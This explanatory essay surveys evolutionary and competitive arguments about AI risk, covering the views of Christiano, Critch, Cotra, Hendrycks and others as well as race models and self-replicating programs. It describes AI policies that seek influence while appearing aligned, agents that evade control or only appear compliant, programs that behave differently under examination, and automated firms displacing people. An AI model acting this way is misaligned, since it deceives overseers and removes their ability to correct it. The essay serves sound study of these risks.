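A more sudden failure starts with competition among *policies*, or ways of choosing what to do. Training an AI system means trying a huge number of policies and refining those that perform well. Suppose training finds a policy that seeks influence and understands its own situation. It will do its assigned task well, because good performance gets it deployed and deployment brings influence. Its score will therefore look just like that of a policy that simply does what people want.

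In this account, training fails to remove influence-seeking policies but does not favor them over honest ones. If 5 out of 100 capable policies seek influence and all 100 get full marks, the share stays at 5 out of 100. The outcome then depends heavily on how often such policies arise, which Christiano says he does not know. He worries that they may be common, because influence is useful for many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it may settle on roughly the right behavior before any policy is sophisticated enough to behave as intended for its own reasons.

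Differences in fitness appear after deployment, when systems that seek influence tend to gain more of it. At first they do this by being useful, such as by earning money for their owners or giving sensible advice. They are hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice also rewards the ability to seem nice. Christiano compares suppressing influence-seeking to an immune system, and says it works only while the overseers understand more than the systems they oversee. If the overseers are also AI systems, they may become influence-seekers themselves. He expects the worst outcome during a shock such as a war or cyberattack, when many systems could stop cooperating at once and people could no longer recover.

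Unlike Bostrom's and Alexander's arguments, this scenario requires AI systems to have goals of their own, at least in the sense that they adjust their behavior to gain influence. Christiano adds that it could also happen in an economy of many interacting agents, with engineers improving an automated company by trial and error. The competing unit would then be larger than any one AI system, but it would still have to pursue influence. A company that grows merely because customers like its prices would not count.

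### Firms that trade mainly with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a hypothetical scenario in which firms compete. Several technology companies sell a management assistant that studies a business's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade with one another. Together with highly flexible robot factories, they form a *production web* that needs nothing from companies outside it.

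For a time people do well. Goods are cheap, and workers replaced by machines receive generous retirement packages, so courts and competition authorities have no obvious harm to act on. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people, unlike machines, need to live.

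Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves, whereas in the first version companies stopped using banks. Countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic* because it does not much matter who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever leads and even if one of them briefly wanders off. Slowing down a single company would therefore change little.

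In this argument, selection acts on firms, which copy one another's software and the practice of managing without people. The argument does not require the software to desire power. The world economy is the setting for selection rather than a unit of it, because it has no rival that could outgrow or imitate it. National economies, however, compete much as firms do in the version of the argument that involves countries with loose and strict rules.

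Retelling a story four times with the same ending illustrates what robustness would mean, but it cannot show that real economies behave this way, because the writer chooses each ending. The stories also assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can put off such changes for years, and customers sometimes object to them.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent the production web

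In the discussion below Critch's post, Christiano objected that the story depends on misaligned AI after all. He asked why a system that runs a company and does what its shareholders want would maximize production instead of benefiting them. With food and oxygen running short, he argued, it should work as hard to secure those as to build factories, and an honest automated chief executive would explain to the board where events were heading.

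Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls add up. He gave the example of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero. He also imagined a board that at first meets regularly with its automated executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels them, even though the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one. On this view, the AI did what its board told it to do, and the problem was that people failed to reach an agreement with one another.

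Christiano objected that a system that keeps the board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment, which alignment research aims to prevent. He also thought that competition would select against human values very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and one investor saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, but in either case the investor ends up thousands of times richer.

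Critch responded that the advantage might lie in cooperation. Production is a simpler goal to agree on than human flourishing, so parts of rival societies that care only about production could find it easier to make deals with one another than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example. He pointed out that an American manufacturer would lose money by giving its best methods to a Chinese competitor, so selection should work against such generosity. Critch did not give an example that met this objection.

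Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that those leaders could force companies to slow down. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch still put the chance at 10% or more that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, but he did not derive the figure from anything. By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that better alignment and better cooperation would both help, and disagreed mainly about which deserved more new researchers.

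Christiano's argument is stronger than Critch's where shareholders are concerned. An AI that served a company's owners would not let them suffocate, and Critch does not explain how owners lose everything while their AI stays loyal. But that loyalty does not protect people who own nothing. If Brook's agents served Brook's owners perfectly, they could still put Ashby's reviewers out of work, or pollute a river that the owners never visit. Economists call such an effect on people outside the decision an *externality*. Better alignment does not remove it unless the owners care about it or somebody makes them pay for it.

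### Depending on AI or merging with it

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the term *obsolescence regime* for a situation in which anyone who does not rely on AI cannot compete. *What we're doing here*, the first post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, introduces the blog as an attempt to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In an obsolescence regime, people, firms and states compete, and the habit of relying on AI spreads among them even if the AI has no goals.

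Once everyone relies on AI, they no longer differ in that respect, and selection for reliance stops. They can still differ in which AI they use and how tightly they constrain it, so an argument about unsafe AI has to rest on those differences. Relying on AI also does not mean letting it decide. Every airline relies on autopilots, for example, but autopilots do not choose the routes. Control passes to AI only if people can no longer judge its advice or do not have time to. *Is it time for a pause?*, a post by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, says the most important step is to pause when the next model would be "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely". That timing fits the argument, since refusing to use AI is still viable before that point.

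The versions so far set people against AI or automated firms. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that people and AI could become a single unit of selection. One biological precedent is mitochondria, which supply animal cells with energy and descend from free-living bacteria. Neither the cell nor the mitochondrion can now reproduce without the other, so it would make little sense to ask whether selection favors mitochondria over cells. If people and AI became as closely joined, partnerships of people and AI would compete with other partnerships, and it would make little sense to ask whether selection favors AI over humans.

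Selection would act on humans and AI as a single unit only if they succeeded or failed together and their partnership passed to its successors as a whole. Heavy use of AI would not be enough. A person who can easily change AI providers is not in such a partnership, and a model that serves millions of people does not depend on any one of them. Joining would not guarantee people a good position either. Mitochondria have kept only a small fraction of their bacterial ancestors' genes, and people too might survive a merger in a much reduced role.

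The table sets out what each version requires.

| Version | What competes | What gets copied | Does the AI need goals of its own? | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI agents | Models, designs, training data | Not to displace people, but to deceive them | People fail to select against harmful traits |
| Bostrom | Minds, then rival powers | Whole minds and rented modules | No | What people value costs more than it earns |
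| Alexander | Firms, states and other competitors | Practices that sacrifice a value | No | Competitors cannot afford to keep the value |
| Christiano, sudden failure | Policies, then deployed systems | Trained policies | Yes | Training produces influence-seekers and overseers miss them |
| Critch | Automated firms | Management software and the habit of doing without people | No, though Christiano disputes this | Firms cannot agree to keep people in control |
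| Cotra | People, firms, states | Reliance on AI | No | Nobody can compete without AI |
| Rainey and Hochberg | Partnerships of people and AI | The partnership as a whole | No | The partners succeed, fail and reproduce together |

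## How fast selection works in a simple model

In 2023, Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered no formal model. The complaint had some force, since such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics, and Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, as Cowen noted on Marginal Revolution. Cowen wanted a model to include two things in particular. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few look for ruthless assistants. The second is that people can write incentive contracts for AIs, as they do for employees, and stop investing in AIs that shirk.

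A model small enough to work by hand can separate the quantities the argument depends on. The numbers for firms and products in the examples below are hypothetical.

### Growth and imitation

In a simple model, a market has two groups of firms. The first group lets its AI agents work unsupervised and starts with 5% of the market. The second supervises its agents and has the other 95%. If the first group grows 8% a year and the second 5%, the first needs about 104 years to reach half the market. If the first group instead grows 35% a year, it needs about 12 years.

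The supervised firms start out 19 times as large, so the others have to outgrow them 19-fold to reach the same size. Each year the ratio between the two groups changes by a factor of 1.08/1.05, or about 1.029, in the slow case and 1.35/1.05, or about 1.286, in the fast one. The time needed is the logarithm of 19 divided by the logarithm of that factor. The starting share affects this time much less than the growth gap does. Starting from 1% instead of 5% lengthens the fast case from 12 years to 18, while cutting the growth gap from 30 percentage points to three lengthens it to about a century, during which laws, technology and the firms themselves could change.

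Unsupervised firms spread faster if supervised firms imitate them. Suppose that every year each supervised firm looks at one other firm, chosen at random but with larger firms more likely to be picked. If that firm is unsupervised, the supervised firm has a 10% chance of dropping supervision too.

| Yearly growth, unsupervised against supervised | Years to half the market, growth alone | Years with imitation |
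|---|---|---|
| 35% against 5% | 12 | 8 |
| 15% against 5% | 32 | 16 |
| 8% against 5% | 104 | 23 |
| 5% against 5% | Never | 30 |

In the last row, unsupervised agents have no advantage and still take half the market within 30 years, because firms copy them. Imitation can therefore spread a fashion as easily as an improvement. The example also assumes that firms copy in only one direction. If unsupervised firms switched back at the same rate, the two flows would cancel and the times would return to those in the middle column. The result depends on whether managers can tell which practice is doing better, and a three-point difference in growth is easy to miss among the other reasons one firm has a better year than another.

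### Accidents

Now suppose the firms growing 35% a year also risk an accident, such as an agent destroying clients' records, that costs a firm 90% of its capital at the end of the year. To recover, the firm must grow tenfold, which takes almost eight years at 35%. Over many years, its average yearly growth factor approaches 1.35 × 0.1^p, where p is the yearly chance of an accident. With a 5% risk, the firm still grows about 20% a year. Above about 11%, it grows more slowly than its supervised rivals, and at 15% it shrinks.

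Average growth is higher than the long-run rate. With a 15% risk, it is still about 17% a year, because the few firms that happen to avoid accidents become very large. This average describes the whole group if there are many firms and their accidents are independent. The group then loses a fairly steady fraction of its capital each year, and it keeps gaining on the supervised firms until the risk reaches about 25%. With risks between 11% and 25%, most unsupervised firms would eventually fall behind, but a lucky minority would grow large enough to make unsupervised agents dominant. If all the firms use the same AI model and one flaw hits them in the same year, the long-run rate applies to the group too, and the limit is 11%.

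Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a starker example of shared risk. In each generation, every copy of an AI agent chooses between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20% only those that followed the rule do. A copy that always chooses the task has the best individual odds, but if every copy does so, the whole line dies out the first time only rule-followers reproduce. The line grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though a copy that chooses with those probabilities reproduces only 68% of the time. The exact split depends on the all-or-nothing outcomes, but any business that relies on thousands of copies of one model runs the same risk of having them all fail at once.

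These calculations leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose an accident costs the firm only 10% of its capital, while customers and neighbors lose many times that amount. The firm could have such an accident every year and still grow by more than 21% annually, compared with 5% for a careful rival. The harm to outsiders slows the firm's growth only if the firm has to pay for it, for example under liability law.

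So accidents can reverse the advantage of unsupervised agents without any regulator, provided they are frequent and the firm bears most of the cost.

### The Price equation

The examples so far treat supervision as all or nothing and assume that each firm's practice stays the same. The Price equation, which the American researcher George Price published in the early 1970s, drops both assumptions. It divides any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

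Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- *z* is the trait, here the autonomy of an AI product. Its average across all products is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next.
- *w* is a product's fitness, here the factor by which its use grows, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- *Cov(w, z)* is the covariance of fitness and autonomy, which is the average of w times z minus the product of their two averages. It is positive if the more autonomous products tend to grow faster.
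- *Δz* is the change in one product's autonomy between its old version and its new one. *E(wΔz)* averages these changes across products after multiplying each by the product's growth.

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures *transmission*, which is any change in the trait from one version to the next.

Suppose three equally common products have autonomy (z) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their use grows by factors (w, their fitness) of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Average autonomy is 0.50 and average fitness is 1.2. The average of w times z is 0.64, so the covariance is 0.64 − (1.2 × 0.50) = 0.04. Dividing by average fitness gives 0.033, so average autonomy rises from 0.50 to 0.533 if the products themselves do not change.

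But if designers cut each product's autonomy by 0.05 at every update, the transmission term is −0.05. This outweighs selection, and average autonomy falls to 0.483. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they do not determine whether the average rises or falls.

The designers have to keep cutting, however, because if they stop after one cut, selection brings the average back above 0.50 in the next period. It also matters who makes the cuts. A cut of 0.15 to one product and none to the others averages 0.05, but it lowers the market average by 0.042 if it falls on the slowest-growing product and by 0.058 if it falls on the fastest-growing one. A safety campaign that persuades only the less successful developers therefore achieves less than the average cut suggests.

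Hendrycks writes that the Price equation formally justifies each of Lewontin's conditions. The equation clarifies them but cannot support a forecast because, as Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, it follows from definitions alone and would be true of any change. Critics have compared it to telling a football team that it will win by scoring more goals. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know that, and that the equation is valuable as a definition of selection. The strength of selection depends on the equation's covariance term, which equals the variance of the trait (0.06 in the example) multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait (0.667). Selection for autonomy therefore weakens if products become more alike, or if additional autonomy brings less additional growth.

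Transmission is usually a minor force in genetics, because cells copy DNA the same way regardless of what it encodes, but it can be a major force in human culture. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Learners preferred teachers who sang complicated songs, but they forgot some details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. The songs became steadily simpler, even though selection favored complexity throughout. AI development is more like the singers' learning than like DNA copying, because developers change a product on purpose between versions.

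Transmission becomes harder to control if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but not what those descendants are like. Average fitness can then decline indefinitely, because nothing guarantees that a program will design a successor as good as itself. Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself.

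### Adding human choice and contracts

Harris's model already contains the first of Cowen's two ingredients, since people control which AIs multiply. This is only partly reassuring, because selection favors deception as well as ability if an AI can gain extra computing power by fooling the people who evaluate it. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. That would help where such tests exist, as they do for arithmetic, but much of what people want from an assistant is hard to score.

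A similar problem arises whenever users copy one another's choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes a 2026 model of 512 users who tell each other which AI assistant they use and how well it serves them, but not what strategy it follows, because they usually don't know. An assistant that pleases its user at other people's expense can spread in such a population even if no user meant to choose a ruthless one.

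People can also knowingly select against their own long-term interests. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares three strategies: avoiding AI, using it to complement one's own skill, and using it as a substitute for that skill. Both ways of using AI spread among people who avoid it, but complementary use declines once some people start using AI as a substitute.

Lo and Zhao identify a further weakness. In their model, it takes effort to work out which AIs have been helpful enough to restore first after a failure, but everyone shares the benefit of better AI. Those who leave the checking to others do better, so checking can die out. Even where it survives, selection may favor some helpfulness but less than people need to avoid decline. Cowen is right that human preferences belong in the model, but whether they are enough depends on how well people judge AIs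 and who makes the effort to do so.

Cowen argues that people could use contracts to get the best possible result from an AI that is indifferent to risk, and a fair amount of work even from one that avoids it. The standard difficulty is that jobs have several parts. Brennan and colleagues cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. If Brook rewards its agents for each shop they finish, the agents may take less care with customer data.

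Brook could add a penalty for careless work, but Brennan and colleagues show that when an agent weighs a task against a rule using fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even when people never reward breaking it. In Lo and Zhao's model, raising the penalty helps only up to a point. If evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties make it more profitable to appear compliant or evade control than to comply. Contracts can therefore change which AIs succeed, but they work best where people can observe the conduct that matters.

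### Models of AI races

Unlike the growth examples, models of AI races focus on how careful competitors choose to be in light of what their rivals might do. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between zero and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

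If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams and enmity e, these effects balance when each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%.

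More surprisingly, the risk rises to 67% if the two teams in the 50% case learn their own abilities or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. In every version, the risk falls as ability becomes more important relative to cutting corners.

No team in this model grows, fails or copies another, so it describes incentives rather than selection. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds selection by letting simulated developers imitate those who earn more. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then repeat its rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

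When the final prize is close and much larger than the profits along the way, the outcome depends mainly on the speed advantage and the risk of a setback. Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast but have a 60% risk of a setback that wipes out their winnings. If two safe developers share the prize and each earns 1 per round, two unsafe developers earn an average of 0.6 each (1.5 × 0.4). An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it earns 1.2 on average and its rival earns nothing. An unsafe developer therefore earns more than a safe one would against either opponent, and others imitate it until everyone is unsafe and earns 0.6, although all would have earned 1 by staying safe.

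At this speed, Han and colleagues find that the dilemma exists for risks between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safe behavior spreads without help. Below 33%, unsafe behavior spreads and also earns the developers more as a group. The dilemma covers a wider range of risks when more than two developers race, because one reckless developer is enough to beat the rest. When the prize is far away, everyday profits matter more and safe strategies usually prevail.

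Caution is warranted about the 33% boundary because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings. They also test a version in which setbacks hurt other developers, but they don't count harm to people outside the race. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) extended the approach to rewards and sanctions. A review of this line of work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that punishing unsafe developers unconditionally can reduce welfare by suppressing beneficial innovation. The same caution applies to this result, since whether such punishment reduces welfare in practice depends on how much harm falls on everyone else.

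Two recent experiments replaced the simulated developers with people and with AI models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This fits the idea that competition changes people's behavior even when their attitude to risk stays the same. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played a similar game. An unsafe step covered 1.5 times the distance of a safe one, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. The models followed more extreme policies than people, whose choices varied more. If developers left such decisions to AI, selection might have less variation to act on, but the common policy could be reckless.

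Other recent models test whether the threat of a shared catastrophe would deter competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it does not, however large the catastrophe. The intuition is that if a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, holding back gives up the prize without preventing the catastrophe.

That reasoning fails if stopping would lead the rival to stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that share a risk determined by their most advanced technology. The race ends if each firm immediately sees whether the other has stopped and both know that the other is rational. It goes at least as far as a firm without competitors would go, and ends at the latest when a firm would gain nothing by advancing further even if its rival stood still. At that point, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and do the same.

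If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race on until disaster. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects. In that case, faster news does not always help, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. *Racing to the precipice* reaches a different result because its competitors learn how capable their rivals are, which can encourage a gamble. In this model, firms learn that a rival has stopped, and learning this promptly can make it safe to stop too.

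## Natural selection or breeding

Under the Price equation, a program that copies itself and one that engineers choose to copy are equally fit if they spread equally fast. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think this overlooks what matters most about AI, which is that people decide which systems to copy and can choose the obedient ones. In *The Selfish Machine?* they therefore deny that selfish AI follows, though they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.

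They call such selection domestication, but *breeding* is the plainer word. It means that people control which systems multiply and choose the traits they want. Biologists usually decide whether animals are domesticated by asking who controls their reproduction. A farmer picks the bull that fathers next year's calves, so cattle are domesticated. Most house cats find their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. A population that regains control of its own reproduction has gone *feral*, and the word also fits AI systems that copy themselves outside human control.

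By this standard, commercial AI is thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided what to build after GPT-4 and when to release it. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself.

### Degrees of natural selection

Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and very different processes meet them. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed comparing these processes by how closely they resemble textbook natural selection. He places them in a *Darwinian space*, where each dimension is one way a process can be more or less like the textbook case. A population of wild finches would be in one corner, far from empires, which grow at one another's expense but have no clear offspring. Boudry and Friederich ask where AI belongs in this space.

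One dimension is copying fidelity. If copying is too inaccurate, improvements are lost before they can add up, and if it is perfect, no variation appears. Plant and animal cells generally make no more than one error per ten billion letters of DNA in each generation. Computers can copy a model without errors, so variation comes chiefly from designers who deliberately alter the next version. Designers can also make much bigger changes, such as throwing out a design and starting again, whereas a finch's beak gets longer by fractions of a millimeter.

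Animals inherit their traits from their parents, but AI companies also take ideas from their rivals, especially rivals that publish their models. Boudry and Friederich think this mixing of lineages weakens natural selection. Bacteria seem to be a counterexample. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that they can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Borrowing makes evolution harder to trace, but it may also make harmful traits spread faster.

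Foresight matters most to the argument. Engineers use it to invent variants and to choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich rightly consider the choosing more important. A breeder whose puppies vary randomly still gets the dogs she wants if she picks the parents well. In the same way, the choosers' aims affect what AI turns into, while copying errors and tangled family trees affect how quickly it changes.

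### What dogs can and cannot prove

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI development counts as natural selection, then argues that natural selection makes things selfish by citing wild animals that nobody bred, such as lions and cuckoos. If the term includes breeding, natural selection often produces the opposite of selfishness, and if it excludes breeding, Hendrycks has yet to show that it governs AI.

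Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their main example. Puppies differ in temper and take after their parents, and owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and many breeds have become meek and obedient. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom they quote, expects the same of AI, writing that a system that didn't do what people wanted would "soon die out".

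However, domesticated animals are not always safe. Some breeders selected dogs for fighting, and the American Bully XL can be dangerous even to its owner. An army that selected AI systems for killing efficiently would be breeding them in the same sense. The dog example shows that the result of breeding depends on what the breeders want, so it doesn't support a prediction that AI will be gentle.

Breeders also produce traits they never wanted. Pug breeders liked flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe, much as the simulated market that charged for text produced wrong sums. Many breeders select without any plan for the breed, which Darwin called *unconscious selection*. A hunter who breeds from his best pointers wants good dogs next season, but over a century he and others like him may change the breed greatly.

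Darwin placed unconscious selection between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and AI markets seem to fit that middle category. The retailers who hire Brook think ahead about their own purchases but very little about how much code across the market goes unapproved.

### Airliners and reactors

Under the heading "Survival of the unsafest?", Boudry and Friederich concede that a market meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and can produce results that nobody in it intended. But they deny that this makes the market blind, because customers, courts and regulators influence which products survive and usually have reasons for preferring one to another.

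Air travel is their best case. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer over the decades. Passengers fear crashes, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident thoroughly. Neglecting safety lowered a company's fitness in this market. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt it.

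Similarly, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste. Early critics had predicted that rival operators would rush to build cheap reactors and that safety would suffer, but engineers' estimates of how often a reactor core might be damaged have fallen. Some analysts now think nuclear regulations are too strict.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing crashes as a warning, but Boudry and Friederich find the airline industry's safety record reassuring. A long fall in the accident rate is better evidence of what a market usually does than two crashes. But airlines and reactors also operate under strict public rules, so their records don't show what competition would have done alone. Boudry and Friederich allow for this, concluding only that competition need not erode safety if customers care about it, regulators insist on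 it or companies have to pay for accidents.

Everybody hears about a plane crash, the dead include the airline's customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. Harm from AI may also lack these features. If one of Brook's agents copies a competitor's product designs, the retailer who hired Brook may never know and might not mind.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on well-understood failures such as loss of coolant, while AI could help someone make a biological weapon or disrupt an election. They answer that wide use also brings many rounds of testing and many kinds of rules, and that none of the people involved is likely to select for an instinct to dominate. This is a fair reply about AI with drives of its own, but a weaker one about an agent that has no such drives and breaks a rule because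 its owner profits.

### Breeders under pressure

Hendrycks anticipated the breeding objection in the appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that the people formally in charge of AI often have little real choice. They keep the systems that help them stay competitive, even if they would ideally want different ones, so most of their decisions are "a function of competition". He sees no point in calling the process artificial when someone selects an AI because it will beat a rival's, and he concludes that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection.

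He adds two practical difficulties. A developer who breeds selfishness out of an agent may make it less fit, and then someone else will sell a more selfish one. People may also notice a bad trait only after they depend on the agent. He compares this with the internet, which nobody can now switch off and redesign to be secure from the start.

Breeding, as defined above, requires people both to control copying and to choose the traits they want. Hendrycks grants that people control copying but disputes that they choose traits freely. Suppose a dog breeder lives on what she earns from puppies, and buyers pay twice as much for dogs that bite strangers. She will breed dogs that bite or lose business to a kennel that does. She still approves every mating, but the buyers in effect decide what her dogs are like. Hendrycks is right that control over copying does little to show that people freely choose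 the traits.

But if buyers pay twice as much for gentle dogs, competition pushes a breeder to produce gentle dogs even if she doesn't care about temper, because competition strengthens whatever buyers reward. Hendrycks's reply therefore refutes the claim that AI must be safe because people choose it, but the examples of lions and cuckoos don't support his own claim about selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich must show that the people whose choices count can recognize harmful traits and have enough reason to select against them, even when the harm falls on someone else. Hendrycks must show that harmful traits win customers or save money in existing markets, and that the gain outweighs fines, lost contracts and bad publicity. Either claim can be established only with evidence about which traits buyers reward, which biology can't supply.

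Hendrycks also tries to shift the burden of proof. He writes that anyone who calls natural selection negligible has to argue either that it won't occur or that it will be weak, which would require slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. This leaves out a third possibility, that selection is intense but deliberate redesign outweighs it, as in the example of the three products.

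The breeding objection also has less force against versions of the argument in which firms compete, because nobody breeds firms. Each retailer chooses between Ashby and Brook, but only a legislature could choose how much human approval the whole market should have.

### Programs that breed and programs people breed

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied the argument to *evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. This distinction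 resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, and they think current research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios.

Tierra, a computer system that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, illustrates natural selection without a breeder. Small programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory and compete for space and processing time, and no one sets them a goal. Some lineages became parasites that lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbor's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to reproduce. Hosts evolved resistance, and then *hyperparasites* evolved that exploited the parasites. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts Tierra as real digital Darwinism, with selfish programs and arms races, though it ran in a closed environment.

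The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, evolves AI agents that write software. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Good versions join the archive and may be picked for later rewriting. The agents also get better at rewriting code, which improves the process that produces new versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard this as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because success depends on two sets of coding problems that people chose, and no agent copies itself in the wild.

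Boudry has the stronger argument here. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine needs a high score on a test, and the researchers can change the test or stop the run. But they no longer have to inspect each variant before it reproduces. If they see only the scores, they know much less about the variants than a breeder knows about animals she handles.

Some cases fall between natural selection and breeding. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs that could overwrite one another when they met. The ability to copy arose by chance mutation, as it may have in early life, rather than being programmed in. But Richards also chose a task, evaluating a polynomial, and gave programs that did it correctly a better chance of meeting others. Copying and problem-solving evolved together, and the pressure to solve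 problems made efficient copying appear sooner.

When Richards penalized running time, programs became more likely to evolve to halt early while the experimenter was checking their answers, but to keep running when they met another program and had a chance to copy themselves. This shows that selection can make programs behave differently under examination even when no intelligence or intention is involved. The behavior wasn't dishonest, since the answers were correct.

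In another letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use until somebody can measure it. They propose checking five properties to place such systems. The table applies their list to the three systems.

| | Tierra | Richards's soup | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| How copies arise | Programs copy themselves | Programs copy themselves, once copying has evolved | The system picks a parent and has a language model rewrite it |
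| What persists | The program's instructions | The program's instructions | The agent's code, in an archive |
| Source of variation | Random errors | Random errors and meetings between programs | Deliberate rewriting |
| What brings success | Copying quickly and resisting parasites | Copying, with an advantage for solving the set task | Scores on coding problems |
| Access to the outside world | None | None | None beyond the test environment |

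Commercial AI agents meet some of the criteria on the same list but not others. They often have access to browsers, company accounts and cloud computers, which none of the three systems has, and their instructions and stored memories can persist from one task to the next. But people normally decide when to start another copy. Rana and Singh say the question for any system is whether it can "become a lineage".

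### Breeding for intelligence

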